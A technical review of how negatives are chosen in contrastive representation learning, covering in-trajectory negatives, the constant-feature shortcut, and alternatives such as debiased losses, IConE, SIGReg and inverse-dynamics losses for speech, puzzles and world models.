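Contrasting neighbouring states can help, even though repulsion can also harm their representations. If all negatives come from other trajectories, a network can identify the positive by any feature that stays constant within a trajectory and differs between trajectories. In a game with a new maze for every episode, the pattern of walls is enough. The loss then does little to make the network encode the agent's position, which changes from step to step and which the agent needs to know. Negatives from the anchor's own trajectory block this shortcut because they show the same walls.

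### The constant-feature shortcut

Suppose that a batch holds 512 pairs of nearby states, each pair from a different maze, and that an encoder maps all states of a maze to a single point, with the embeddings of different mazes orthogonal to each other. At a temperature of 0.1, the InfoNCE loss is 0.02, compared with 6.24 under complete collapse, although the embeddings carry no information about where the agent is within its maze.

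If the batch instead holds two pairs from each of 256 mazes, one of each anchor's 511 negatives comes from its own trajectory. The shortcut doesn't distinguish this negative from the positive, so the encoder's loss rises to 0.70. To get the loss below log 2, or 0.69, the encoder has to encode something that changes within a trajectory.

A result by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, the paper that gave InfoNCE its name, explains why. For an anchor x and a positive x⁺, the ideal score is, up to a constant, the logarithm of p(x⁺|x)/p(x⁺), where p(x⁺) is the probability of drawing x⁺ as a negative. Let c be the maze, which every state reveals. The score then splits into two parts:

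log [p(x⁺|x) / p(x⁺)] = log [1/p(c)] + log [p(x⁺|x) / p(x⁺|c)]

The term log [1/p(c)] rewards recognising the maze, and the remaining part rewards recognising the moment. If there are 600 equally common mazes with 20 equally common positions each, and the anchor narrows the positive down to four positions, the maze contributes log 600 = 6.40 and the moment only log 5 = 1.61. If all negatives come from the anchor's maze, the probability of drawing x⁺ as a negative is p(x⁺|c), and the maze term disappears.

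A perfectly trained network would learn to recognise both a maze's walls and progress through it, even with negatives from other mazes. In practice, the walls are probably easier to recognise, and recognising them brings the loss close to its minimum, which leaves little gradient for anything else.

### The speaker's voice

Van den Oord and colleagues trained speech models with and without the anchor's own sequence among the negatives, a comparison no one seems to have made for Atari agents. Their method, contrastive predictive coding (CPC), turns a recording into one embedding every 10 milliseconds, summarises the past, and uses InfoNCE to predict the embeddings of the next 12 steps. They trained it on 100 hours of speech from 251 speakers, in windows of 1.28 seconds. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which of 41 phones, or speech sounds, the speaker was producing at each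 moment.

| Source of negatives | With the current window | Without the current window |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed speakers | 64.6% | 57.3% |
| Same speaker | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| Current window only | 65.2% | – |

Leaving out the current window reduced performance by 7.3 points when the other negatives came from mixed speakers, but by only 0.9 points when they came from the same speaker. Differences between voices are the obvious explanation. San Roman, Khentout and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Fast Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Speech Units*, point out that when the negatives include several speakers, a network can solve the contrastive task just by distinguishing speakers. Negatives from the same speaker force it to encode what the person is saying.

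Some negatives from the current window must also be false, because neighbouring frames often belong to the same phone. These false negatives evidently did little harm, since negatives from that window alone gave almost the best result. Two random frames in the window are 0.43 seconds apart on average, so most pairs probably come from different phones.

*Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning* (2021) reports a similar benefit for finding the boundaries between speech sounds. On Buckeye, a set of recorded conversations, the boundary score rose from 71.96 with negatives from mixed recordings to 80.23 with negatives from the same recording. On TIMIT, another speech dataset, it rose only from 86.3 to 86.73. Scores for word boundaries improved by about three points on both datasets. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information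 in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) reports that negatives from the same speaker have since become more common because they give better phone classification.

Speaker recognition needs representations that preserve information about the voice. Contrastive methods therefore assume that each negative comes from a different person, and *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) notes that researchers generally consider the occasional false negative negligible. Negatives from the anchor's own recording would all be false negatives because they share its speaker.

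### Objects that never move

Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021), in *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, produced the shortcut deliberately in a world model, a network that predicts how an environment responds to actions. Their model encodes an image as a set of vectors, ideally one for each object, and predicts how an action changes them. For each state, the loss is

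L = H(ẑₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) + max(0, γ − H(z̄, zₜ))

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted next embedding, z̄ is the embedding of one negative, and H is a scaled average of the squared distances between object vectors. Unlike InfoNCE, this loss stops pushing once the negative is at a distance of γ.

Biza and colleagues used 5 × 5 grids containing five objects, drawn as either flat shapes or 3D cubes. They tested how often the predicted embedding was closer to the embedding of the true future state than to that of any other candidate. When all five objects could move, predictions ten steps ahead were right 100% of the time. When two of the five were immovable, accuracy fell to 12%.

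The two fixed objects have 25 × 24 = 600 possible placements, so their positions almost always distinguish one episode from another. The standard method draws the negative at random from a batch, so with 1,000 training episodes of 100 steps each, the negative comes from the anchor's own episode only about 0.1% of the time. The resulting model located the two fixed objects and did not represent movement at all.

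Drawing half the negatives from the same episode raised ten-step accuracy to 95% for the flat shapes and 74% for the cubes. The paper's detailed results differ slightly from these headline figures, most clearly for the cubes:

| Steps ahead | Shapes, random negatives | Shapes, half from same episode | Cubes, random negatives | Cubes, half from same episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 99.8% | 61.6% | 96.3% |
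| 5 | 22.1% | 98.3% | 16.2% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 14.0% | 95.8% | 9.9% | 68.2% |

This is strong evidence for the shortcut because only the source of the negatives changed. But Biza and colleagues designed the environment to provoke the failure, so we can't infer much about other tasks from the size of the gain.

### Atari results that depend on the metric

Biza and colleagues also trained the model on Pong and Space Invaders. To make the episodes more varied, they let a trained agent play for a random number of steps before recording ten random actions. They measured accuracy with a global metric, which compares the true future state with 99 states from other episodes, and a local metric, which compares it with the other states of the same episode. The table gives results for the version with five object vectors.

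| Game and steps ahead | Negatives | Global metric | Local metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, 1 | Random | 99.8% | 29.4% |
| Space Invaders, 1 | Half from same episode | 98.3% | 77.9% |
| Space Invaders, 10 | Random | 96.4% | 17.5% |
| Space Invaders, 10 | Half from same episode | 46.5% | 37.7% |
| Pong, 1 | Random | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| Pong, 1 | Half from same episode | 88.4% | 98.5% |
| Pong, 10 | Random | 52.8% | 67.7% |
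| Pong, 10 | Half from same episode | 27.0% | 54.5% |

In Space Invaders, a model trained with random negatives nearly always identified the right episode but did little better than guessing at the right moment among the episode's ten or so states. In-trajectory negatives more than doubled local accuracy and halved global accuracy at ten steps. In Pong, they lowered both measures at ten steps. Random negatives already gave good local accuracy there, so the shortcut was probably not much of a problem.

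Biza and colleagues warn that a model trained with negatives from the same episode may leave out constant features that matter for long-term reward, and the lower scores on the global metric illustrate this risk. Adding more negatives did not substitute for choosing them well. In Pong, ten-step global accuracy was about the same with one random negative as with 4,096.

Biza and colleagues also found difficult negatives by drawing them from other episodes at the same time step as the anchor. This helped when every episode started at the beginning of the game. Ten-step global accuracy rose from 6.2% to 20.0% in Pong and from 16.3% to 34.2% in Space Invaders. The gains were smaller with better training settings from a later study. Negatives from other trajectories can therefore be informative, as long as the model can't identify them by an easy feature.

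### How CRTR samples its negatives

In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to puzzles. They wanted the distance between two states' embeddings to reflect the number of moves between the states, so that a program could solve a puzzle by repeatedly moving to the neighbouring state closest to the goal. The usual contrastive method pairs a state with a later one from the same trajectory and takes negatives from other trajectories.

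This fails in Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked positions. Each trajectory has its own maze, and the network identified positive pairs with nearly perfect accuracy almost from the start of training. But the embeddings from each trajectory formed a tight cluster, and the distances between embeddings corresponded poorly to the number of moves.

Ziarko and colleagues divide each state sᵢ into a context c, which stays constant throughout the trajectory, and a temporal part fᵢ, which changes. In Sokoban, the context is the walls and target positions, and the temporal part is the positions of the player and boxes. In the idealised version of their method, all negatives share the anchor's context.

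Their argument uses mutual information, written I(X; X⁺), which measures how much knowing the anchor X reduces uncertainty about the positive X⁺. With context C, the chain rule gives

I(X; X⁺ | C) = I(X; X⁺) − I(X⁺; C) + I(X⁺; C | X)

When the negatives share the anchor's context, the contrastive objective is a lower bound on the left-hand side. The last term is zero if the context adds no information about the positive once the anchor is known, as in Sokoban, where every state shows the walls. The left-hand side then equals the usual contrastive target minus the information that the positive carries about the context.

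The argument explains why the walls stop being useful, but it doesn't prove that the network removes them. Any feature that all candidates share adds the same amount to every similarity, and the softmax cancels it. Encoding that feature then doesn't affect the loss, unless it uses capacity that the network needs for something else. The assumption is also easier to justify for complete states than for embeddings, which may have lost part of the maze. Ziarko and colleagues therefore checked the embeddings and estimated a higher conditional mutual information with their method than with the usual one, in both Sokoban and Digit Jumper.

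The practical version, CRTR, does not require knowing the context. It draws several positive pairs from each trajectory in the batch, so each pair's in-trajectory negatives come from the other pairs in its trajectory. The repetition factor R is the number of pairs per trajectory. R = 1 is the usual method, and R = 2 gives each anchor one other pair from its own trajectory, as in the example with 256 mazes.

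### Results on five puzzles

Ziarko and colleagues compared CRTR with the usual contrastive method on Sokoban, Rubik's Cube, the 15-puzzle, Lights Out, and Digit Jumper, in which the number on each square sets how far the next jump goes. With the same search budget, CRTR's success rate was among the highest on every puzzle. It gained most on Sokoban and Digit Jumper, the two puzzles with a constant layout, as the theory predicts.

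CRTR also helped on Rubik's Cube, which has no constant context. With search limited to 6,000 states, CRTR solved 63% of cubes and the usual method 54%. Without search, moving to the closest neighbour at each step, CRTR solved all 1,000 test cubes within 6,000 moves. Its solutions averaged 449 moves, compared with 1,830 for the usual method, though any cube can be solved in 26. On the 15-puzzle, CRTR averaged 82 moves and the usual method 120. Sokoban remained hard without search, probably because a wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

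Ziarko and colleagues suggest that slowly changing features can act as a temporary context. A single turn leaves much of the cube unchanged, and for well-scrambled cubes, counting the differences between two states identifies positive pairs with 90% accuracy. The same explanation might apply to recordings of a robotic hand, where the rank correlation with time was more than 0.9 for CRTR's distances, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the usual method. Ziarko and colleagues call this result a little surprising and do not fully understand it.

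A repetition factor of R = 2 improved performance in every environment tested, but higher values caused a slight decline in Sokoban and a large one in many other puzzles. Using only in-trajectory negatives also made performance worse, probably because training then doesn't control the distances between states from different trajectories, which a search has to compare.

### Negatives without a positive of their own

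How the in-trajectory negatives enter the batch also matters. Ziarko and colleagues tried the more obvious approach of giving each anchor one extra negative from its trajectory, either a random state, the first state or the last. For Rubik's Cube, where the last state is always the solved cube, they replaced it with a random state further from the solution. None of these versions worked well. The researchers suspected that the extra negatives produced very large gradients and destabilised training.

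Rescaling the extra similarities supported this suspicion. On cubes scrambled with ten moves, the rescaled version did about as well as CRTR, but it did worse with 15 or 20. In Sokoban, only CRTR gave a consistent improvement.

The proposed explanation is that the extra negatives don't belong to any positive pair. In CRTR, every negative also belongs to a positive pair, so while one anchor pushes it away, another state pulls it back. An extra negative is only pushed, so it can drift arbitrarily far. It also closely resembles the anchor, which makes the push stronger.

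The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. According to the published formula, the versions with extra negatives also leave the positive out of the denominator. In ordinary InfoNCE, the total push fades as the positive's share of the denominator approaches 1, but without the positive there, it does not. This alone could make training unstable. A fair test would add the extra negatives to the ordinary loss, with and without positives of their own.

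### Exploration and video backgrounds

Negatives from the same trajectory can also help an agent explore. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained agents without any external reward. The agents instead received an internal reward for reaching states whose future is hard to predict, measured as the distance between the embedding of the current state and action and that of a later state. They borrowed CRTR's repetition factor and measured exploration by counting the distinct states each agent visited. In-episode negatives improved exploration for a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze and for a robotic arm that moves a cube between bins. The paper reports no comparable benefit for a four-legged robot in a larger maze.

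This is weaker evidence about representations than the puzzle results. The internal reward depends on distances between embeddings, so changing the negatives also changes what the agent seeks out. The observations contain joint angles, speeds and positions but no image of the maze, so a shortcut would probably have to use slowly changing features.

*Contrastive Variational Reinforcement Learning for Complex Observations* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced CVRL, an agent that uses in-trajectory negatives without any special sampling. CVRL resembles Dreamer but uses InfoNCE instead of reconstructing camera images. From a batch of B sequences with T images each, it matches each state to its own image and treats the other BT − 1 images as negatives. Ma and colleagues expect the model to use images from other sequences to learn which features matter despite changing scenery, and images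 from the same sequence to learn how the scene develops.

The CVRL experiments tested the contrastive loss as a whole, not this division of labour. CVRL outscored a version with image reconstruction on all ten robot-control tasks with natural video backgrounds. In the task of making a simulated walker walk, for example, it scored 941.5 against 297.7. A method can therefore perform well even when its batches are full of neighbouring states. The result also weakens the suggestion by Sun and colleagues that InfoNCE should struggle with moving backgrounds as reconstruction does.

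The result was less clear for the running cheetah, where CVRL scored 248.7, below the 284.8 of a version that learned its representation only from rewards and dynamics. With plain backgrounds, Dreamer also scored much higher than CVRL on running, by 894.5 to 528.1 for the cheetah and 824.6 to 377.7 for the walker. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive learning depends heavily on the choice of negatives and that their choice was very simple. They did not test whether using neighbouring states as negatives caused the low scores.

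### Why the evidence seems to conflict

The studies that found benefits from same-trajectory negatives made a different comparison from the study that reported harm. For speech, grid worlds and puzzles, researchers kept the contrastive loss and changed where the negatives came from. Lee and colleagues instead changed the loss in their Atari experiments while using the same sequences, so their result doesn't show that the contrastive loss would have done better with negatives only from other sequences.

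The tasks also differ in what changes from one state to the next. A turn of the cube changes the distance to the solution, and a new phone changes what a speaker is saying. When the cheetah stands still in front of a moving video, only the background changes. This difference is the most plausible reason for the different results, but it is an inference, because no study has varied only the relevance of the changes.

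The time between two states matters because states further apart usually differ more. The table gives the average time between two random states in a trajectory or training window, calculated from its length.

| Experiment | Length | Average distance | Result with in-trajectory negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, Lee and colleagues | 10 steps | 4 steps | Worse than decorrelation |
| Atari, Biza and colleagues | 10 steps | 4 steps | Mixed |
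| Rubik's Cube, Ziarko and colleagues | 21 moves | 7 moves | Better |
| Grid worlds, Biza and colleagues | 100 steps | 34 steps | Much better |
| Speech, van den Oord and colleagues | 128 frames | 43 frames | Better with mixed speakers |
| 15-puzzle, Ziarko and colleagues | 150 moves | 50 moves | Better |

The pattern fits the idea that distant states make safer negatives, but the number of steps between two states is only a rough guide to how much they differ. One turn of a Rubik's Cube face moves 20 of the cube's 54 stickers, while one step in Atari may move a ball by a few pixels.

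The right distance also depends on how much detail the task needs. In *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) group states into larger units, such as the rooms of a building. They treat nearby states as positives and describe negatives as states from other trajectories or from distant parts of the same one. In their maze, the embeddings formed clear clusters when they drew the time gap between a state and its positive from a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked, but not when they drew it from a Gaussian. An agent that has to catch a ball would need finer distinctions than these clusters preserve.

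The CRTR experiments suggest that InfoNCE may need a positive for every negative to train stably, but that apparently isn't enough for good results. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, nearly every negative was also the target of a prediction, but the contrastive loss still scored below decorrelation.

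## How can collapse be prevented without separating similar samples?

A training method can avoid separating similar samples by changing which pairs it pushes apart, which pairs it pulls together, which samples share a batch, or how it prevents collapse. Most of these changes need outside information about which samples are similar, such as a label, a similarity score or the time between two states. They fail when that information is wrong, and several still depend on a varied batch.

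### Correcting for false negatives without finding them

The debiased contrastive loss of Chuang and colleagues estimates what the repulsion would be if every negative came from another class. It needs the class prior π, the probability that a random sample shares the anchor's class. The average of exp(s/τ) over random samples equals π times its average over the anchor's class plus 1 − π times its average over all other classes. The loss solves this equation for the other classes, using the positive to estimate the average for the anchor's own class. With N negatives, this gives

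g = max{ [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) − π exp(s₊/τ)] / (1 − π), exp(−1/τ) }

ℓ = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + N g) ]

The lower limit exp(−1/τ) applies because no cosine can fall below −1.

Suppose an anchor has a positive at cosine 0.8, one same-class negative at 0.8 and nine unrelated negatives at 0. With a temperature of 0.5 and π = 0.1, the average of exp(cosine/temperature) over all ten negatives is 1.40. The corrected value g is 1.00, which equals the average over the nine unrelated negatives.

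The loss still pushes the same-class negative away, with a force of 0.74 compared with 0.52 under InfoNCE. But the subtracted term also adds a pull of 0.74 on the positive. If the positive were a random member of the class, the push and the extra pull would cancel over many batches. In SimCLR the positive is another crop of the same image, so the extra pull acts on that crop and the false negative keeps moving away. Huynh and colleagues similarly criticize the correction for giving positives more weight without identifying any false negatives.

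The correction adds almost no computation. Its best result was a gain of 4.26 points on STL-10. Its main weakness is the prior, which is 1/K for K equal classes but has to be guessed for unlabelled data. A single value also can't suit both common and rare classes, or both states with many near-duplicates and states with none.

At low temperatures the loss can subtract too much. With a temperature of 0.1, a positive with similarity 0.9 and the same-class negative with similarity 0.5, the subtracted term is 810, while the average over the negatives is only 16. The lower limit then applies, and the anchor pushes nothing away. Complete collapse is still a bad solution, because the positive and the negatives are then equally similar to the anchor and the loss is the same as under InfoNCE. Like InfoNCE, the debiased loss depends on the current batch, which it uses to estimate its averages.

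### Detecting false negatives

Huynh and colleagues try to identify the false negatives. They make eight extra crops of the anchor's image and score each negative by its highest similarity to any of them. The extra crops help because, if the anchor's image shows a dog, a photograph of another dog's fur may resemble a crop of the first dog's fur even if it doesn't resemble a crop of its head. They then either remove the highest-scoring negatives from the loss or attract them to the anchor as additional positives.

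Attraction raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.75 points over SimCLR, compared with 1.02 for elimination. But attraction is more sensitive to errors, and only about 40% of the detected samples shared the anchor's class. Wrongly eliminating one of 8,190 negatives has little effect, while wrongly attracting it pulls samples from different classes together. Scoring negatives against the anchor alone, without the extra crops, made attraction less accurate than SimCLR, but elimination still helped.

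Most of the added training time comes from the extra crops. Training SimCLR with them nearly tripled its training time and raised accuracy from 66.41% to 68.50%. Also adding attraction raised accuracy to 70.42% and lengthened training by only about 1%.

### Similarity thresholds

Jian and colleagues use a simpler rule in RzenEmbed, their retrieval model. They drop a negative from the loss if its similarity to the positive exceeds a fixed threshold.

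Suppose the anchor is a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog, and its positive is the caption "A Samoyed lying in the snow". The batch also contains "A white Samoyed resting on snow", which describes the photograph equally well, and "A husky lying in the snow", which names the wrong breed. The second Samoyed caption has a similarity of 0.95 to the positive, and the husky caption has 0.91. Their cosines with the photograph are 0.78 and 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the positive and 0.1 for each of 100 unrelated captions. The table shows the pushes at a temperature of 0.1.

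| Threshold | Push on second Samoyed caption | Push on husky caption | Push on all unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 2.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.93 | Removed | 3.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | Removed | Removed | 0.84 |

A threshold of 0.93 removes the false negative and makes the loss push harder on the husky caption, which teaches the model to tell the breeds apart. A threshold of 0.90 removes the husky caption too, and the total push falls from 4.11 to 0.84. No threshold would work if the batch also held "A fluffy white dog in winter", because this correct caption, at 0.85, is less similar to the positive than the husky caption is. The same problem would arise with the nearly identical Pong frames on either side of a missed ball.

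A threshold is also risky early in training. If a large common component gives all embeddings a similarity above 0.93, the filter removes every negative, and repulsion stops when it is needed to spread the embeddings apart. Removing a fixed number of negatives avoids this, as does computing the similarities with a separate, already trained network. The risk is smaller for RzenEmbed, which starts from a pretrained model and uses the filter only in its second stage of training.

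RzenEmbed also multiplies each remaining negative's exponential term in the loss by exp(αs), where s is the negative's similarity to the anchor and α is positive. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature for the negatives, so the loss pushes any false negative that the filter misses more strongly away from the anchor. The model achieved the best overall score on MMEB, a benchmark for retrieval across text, images and video. But it also used new data, a learned temperature and an average of several trained models, so the score doesn't measure the benefit of the filter alone.

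*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the same dilemma in text search. Search models often train with negative passages that an existing model ranks highly but nobody has labelled as correct answers. As the model improves, more of these passages turn out to be correct answers. But without such close negatives, the loss provides almost no gradient.

One solution is to have a language model write negatives that are deliberately wrong. To write one, the language model lists what a passage must contain to answer the query, then changes one of those requirements. Adding these passages to the usual negatives raised a standard ranking score by 1.0 to 3.0 points out of 100 on four benchmarks. The method requires a strong language model and careful instructions. With plain instructions, adding the passages lowered the score on three of the four benchmarks, because the search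 model learned to recognise machine-written text instead of wrong answers.

### Choosing positives by label, return or behaviour

Labels are the most reliable source of additional positives, and Huynh and colleagues used them to get their gain of 8.18 points. But labels are expensive, and pulling a whole class together can erase differences within it.

In reinforcement learning, the return can take the place of a label. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γᵏ, where k is the number of steps until the reward and the discount γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps before a reward of 1 has a return of 0.904, and the next state has a return of 0.914. A method that treats states with similar returns as positives would pull these two states together rather than push them apart.

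According to Echchahed and Castro, when nearby embeddings have similar values (expected returns), the network that estimates those values has an easier task and generalises better to new states.

However, two states can have the same return and still need different actions. If a ball approaches from the left in one state and from the right in the other, merging the two states would harm the policy. Also, before the agent has found any reward, every state has a return of zero, so every pair is a positive pair and the encoder can collapse.

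Behaviour-based methods compare what happens after each state. Echchahed and Castro call the broader family metric-based, because it shapes the embedding space to match a distance that is relevant to the task. For a fixed policy in an environment without randomness, a common distance between states s and u is

d(s, u) = |r(s) − r(u)| + γ d(s′, u′)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ and u′ are the states that follow. Two corridors with different wallpaper have distance zero if the agent collects the same rewards in both. Unlike a match on total return, this requires the rewards to agree at every step. But it has the same weakness at the start of training, because d is zero everywhere if the agent never receives a reward. Replacing the difference in reward with a difference in the policy's actions avoids this, but a policy that hasn't learned anything yet provides poor guidance.

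Both approaches usually compare pairs within the current batch. If the batch comes from one short stretch of play, its returns may all be similar, leaving few useful negatives.

### Changing which samples meet

An agent that learns to predict the future needs sequences of consecutive states, but its contrastive loss can leave out negatives within a minimum number of steps of the anchor. In the earlier example of 50 sequences of 50 states, excluding negatives within five steps would remove only 0.4% of a typical anchor's negatives but 92% of its repulsion at a temperature of 0.1. This has almost no downside, but the benefit is inferred from the arithmetic rather than measured.

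Taking negatives only from other episodes avoids neighbours, but it lets the encoder rely on features that never change within an episode. This shortcut made long-range predictions worse in the grid worlds of Biza and colleagues. It is safer to keep distant states from the same trajectory as negatives and leave out only the close ones. This requires long sequences, because in a sequence of ten states, no state is more than five steps from an anchor in the middle.

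Jian and colleagues do something similar with video. They cut long videos into short clips, each with its own description, and use clips from the same video as negatives for one another. The clips often share people and scenery, so the model has to learn what happens in each one. They also draw every batch from a single dataset, except for image classification data, deliberately giving up some variety to keep the negatives difficult.

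Larger batches weaken the repulsion on any one false negative but need more memory. More varied batches help methods that use batch statistics. An agent's batches can be varied by drawing sequences from many episodes and from both old and new policies. But variety provides no information about which close negatives a contrastive loss should not push away.

### IConE: repulsion outside the batch

IConE, the method of Almpanakis and Kreshuk, keeps one learned reference vector for every training image. The encoder's loss only attracts. It pulls the crops of an image towards each other and towards the image's reference vector. The repulsion acts on the reference vectors, through a penalty over the whole dataset of N images:

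L_div = (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} max(0, eᵢ · eⱼ)²

where eᵢ is the reference vector of image i, scaled to length one. The current batch plays no part in this penalty, so the method works even with one image per batch.

IConE's gains were largest with small batches. Almpanakis and Kreshuk compared methods on six sets of three-dimensional medical scans by assigning each scan the class of its nearest neighbour. With batches of four, IConE reached an accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 55.8% for the best other method. With batches of 64, the accuracies were closer, at 62.5% and 59.1%. On two-dimensional images, VICReg was the most accurate method at larger batch sizes.

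IConE doesn't use class labels, so it still pushes apart the reference vectors of two similar organs. But it does so more gently than InfoNCE at a low temperature. The push is proportional to the cosine, so IConE pushes a pair at 0.8 twice as hard as a pair at 0.4. InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1 would push it 55 times as hard. IConE also stops pushing once two reference vectors are at right angles.

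A version with labels removes the problem by keeping one reference vector per class instead of one per image. With batches of four on the two-dimensional images, it reached 82.4%, compared with 78.2% for cross-entropy and 74.1% for SupCon.

IConE's pairwise penalty compares all pairs of reference vectors, which takes a lot of memory on large datasets. It took 2.2 GB in total for 5,000 images but would take 637 GB for 100,000. Replacing it with a variance and covariance penalty on the reference vectors reduces the memory for 100,000 images to 1.7 GB and changes accuracy by only one or two points. IConE would be harder to use with an agent, because the agent's replay buffer keeps changing and may contain thousands of nearly identical states, each needing its own vector. The published experiments cover only fixed sets of images.

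### SIGReg: shaping the distribution

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, prevent collapse by training the embeddings to follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. They prove that, for linear classifiers, unequal spread increases the error on at least some later tasks. Their penalty, SIGReg, projects the n embeddings of a batch onto random directions and compares the projections with a standard bell curve. For a direction a, it computes

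φ(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(i t a · zᵢ)  and  T = n ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt

and averages T over many directions. In the exponent, the i before t is the imaginary unit. The function φ describes the whole distribution of the projections, exp(−t²/2) is its value for the bell curve, and w is a weight that keeps the integral finite.

If half the projections are at −1 and half at 1, their variance is 1 and VICReg's variance penalty is zero. But φ(t) is then cos t, which is −0.42 at t = 2, compared with 0.14 for the bell curve. SIGReg therefore penalises two tight clusters that VICReg does not, even if the clusters are two classes. The problem is smaller with hundreds of classes, because the projections of many evenly spread clusters look like a bell curve even if each class is a single point.

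LeJEPA has only one loss weight to tune, and its computation grows linearly with the number of samples and dimensions. It reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large network. However, SIGReg computes its penalty over the current batch, and the theory assumes independent samples, but consecutive states are not independent. When the samples in a batch are similar, SIGReg still pushes their embeddings to spread as widely as those of a varied batch, which can enlarge trivial differences.

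Small batches can also hide dimensional collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) optimised batches of 256 embeddings that spanned only 32 of 64 dimensions, and SIGReg's test could not tell 90% of these batches from a true Gaussian. Using more random directions did not help, but using batches of 1,024 did for embeddings that spanned 48 dimensions. The variance of such embeddings differs only slightly between random directions, and chance variation in a small batch hides the difference.

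SIGReg also penalizes duplicates only weakly. One repeated image in a batch of 256 raises the penalty by just 0.8%. This is an advantage when similar samples should stay close together, because separating a single close pair barely lowers the penalty. Das and Chaudhari, however, regard it as a flaw, since large datasets often contain duplicates.

PolarReg matches the lengths of the embeddings and the cosines between all pairs of images to the values expected of a Gaussian. A single duplicate raises the cosine term to 6.2 times its usual value. In a batch of 256 images with 256-dimensional embeddings, even the most similar pair has a target cosine of only about 0.26. PolarReg therefore pushes similar images apart more strongly than SIGReg does, yet it improved final ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points over LeJEPA and its variants. Covering the embedding space better seems to have helped more on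 ImageNet than tolerating similar pairs would have.

### Which samples do world models compare?

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model from camera images. The model predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action, and SIGReg prevents collapse. Each batch contains 128 sequences of four frames, with five simulation steps between frames.

LeWorldModel computes SIGReg separately for the 128 first frames, the 128 second frames and so on, rather than for all 512 frames together, then averages the four results. The penalty therefore never compares two frames of the same sequence. A batch could still contain neighbouring sequences from one episode, but this should be rare. With 20,000 episodes and uniform sampling, a batch would contain on average only 0.4 pairs of sequences from the same episode.

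If SIGReg were computed on the pooled embeddings from all time steps, it would push neighbouring frames apart, because the expected penalty would be about four times as high if all four frames of each sequence had the same embedding as it would be for independent samples. If SIGReg were computed separately for each time step, giving the four frames the same embedding would not change the expected penalty. Maes and colleagues found that the embeddings of successive frames came to follow increasingly straight paths, and they suggest that this happened because SIGReg did not constrain the embeddings across time.

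LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into position. PLDM, an earlier world model with VICReg-style penalties, succeeded in 78%. In the version of PLDM that Maes and colleagues trained, one penalty also requires variance within each trajectory, so it pushes nearly identical frames apart when the agent stands still.

Comparing frames from different episodes does not help LeWorldModel when the whole dataset has little variety. It planned less well than PLDM on Two-Room, a simple navigation task in which little varies except the agent's position. Maes and colleagues suggest that embeddings of such data are hard to match to a Gaussian with many dimensions. But a linear model recovered the agent's position equally well from both models' embeddings, so the poor planning may have another cause. LeWorldModel also uses batch normalisation after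 its encoder, which is a second way its embeddings depend on the batch.

Some recent world models still use negatives. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) trains a model to assign high probability to the true next state and low probability to next states from other transitions in the mini-batch. If a batch contains many neighbouring states, this training could still push similar states apart.

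### Predicting the action

SIGReg keeps the embeddings varied, but as *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) points out, it doesn't determine which kinds of variation matter. An inverse-dynamics loss supplies some of that information by training a small network to infer the action from two consecutive embeddings:

L_action = ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

A loss for predicting the action between consecutive states discourages collapse, because a collapsed encoder can do no better than guess the average action. The loss separates consecutive states only as much as needed to recognise the action, so it does not reward separating two frames that differ only in a moving background. It also works on one transition at a time, without batch statistics.

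However, this loss alone can merge states that are far apart. Suppose an agent on a line can move one step left, one step right, or stay. If the encoder records only the position's remainder when divided by 3, the change in remainder always identifies the action, but positions 0, 3 and 6 get the same embedding. The loss also ignores anything the agent cannot influence, such as the layout of a maze or the path of an opponent.

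*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines it with SIGReg. The paper argues that a penalty on the distribution of embeddings cannot detect the loss of information about actions, because varied images are enough to keep the penalty low. Its network compares its response to the observed change with its response to no change, which prevents it from guessing the action from the current state alone.

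Raising the weight of the action loss from 0.05 to 5 increased success on Two-Room from 85.2% to 92.8%, and raising it to 10 gave no further gain. With noisy camera images, the full method raised success on Push-T from 15.3% to 81.5%, though part of that gain must come from a second training stage that uses noisy images. The method needs recorded actions, and its benefit may depend on the rest of the loss. When Maes and colleagues tuned PLDM on Push-T, the best weight they found for its inverse-dynamics loss was zero. Qiao and colleagues mention two concurrent world models, SMWM and Delta-JEPA, that rely on inverse dynamics alone to prevent collapse.

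### Checking related pairs during training

The most direct check for harmful separation is to track the average cosine similarity of pairs that should stay close, such as neighbouring states that call for the same action or images with the same label, alongside that of unrelated pairs. A few hundred pairs of each kind, set aside before training, can be measured at regular intervals, with any batch-normalisation layers using stored averages so that the result doesn't depend on the batch. It helps to do this for both the projection head and the main network.

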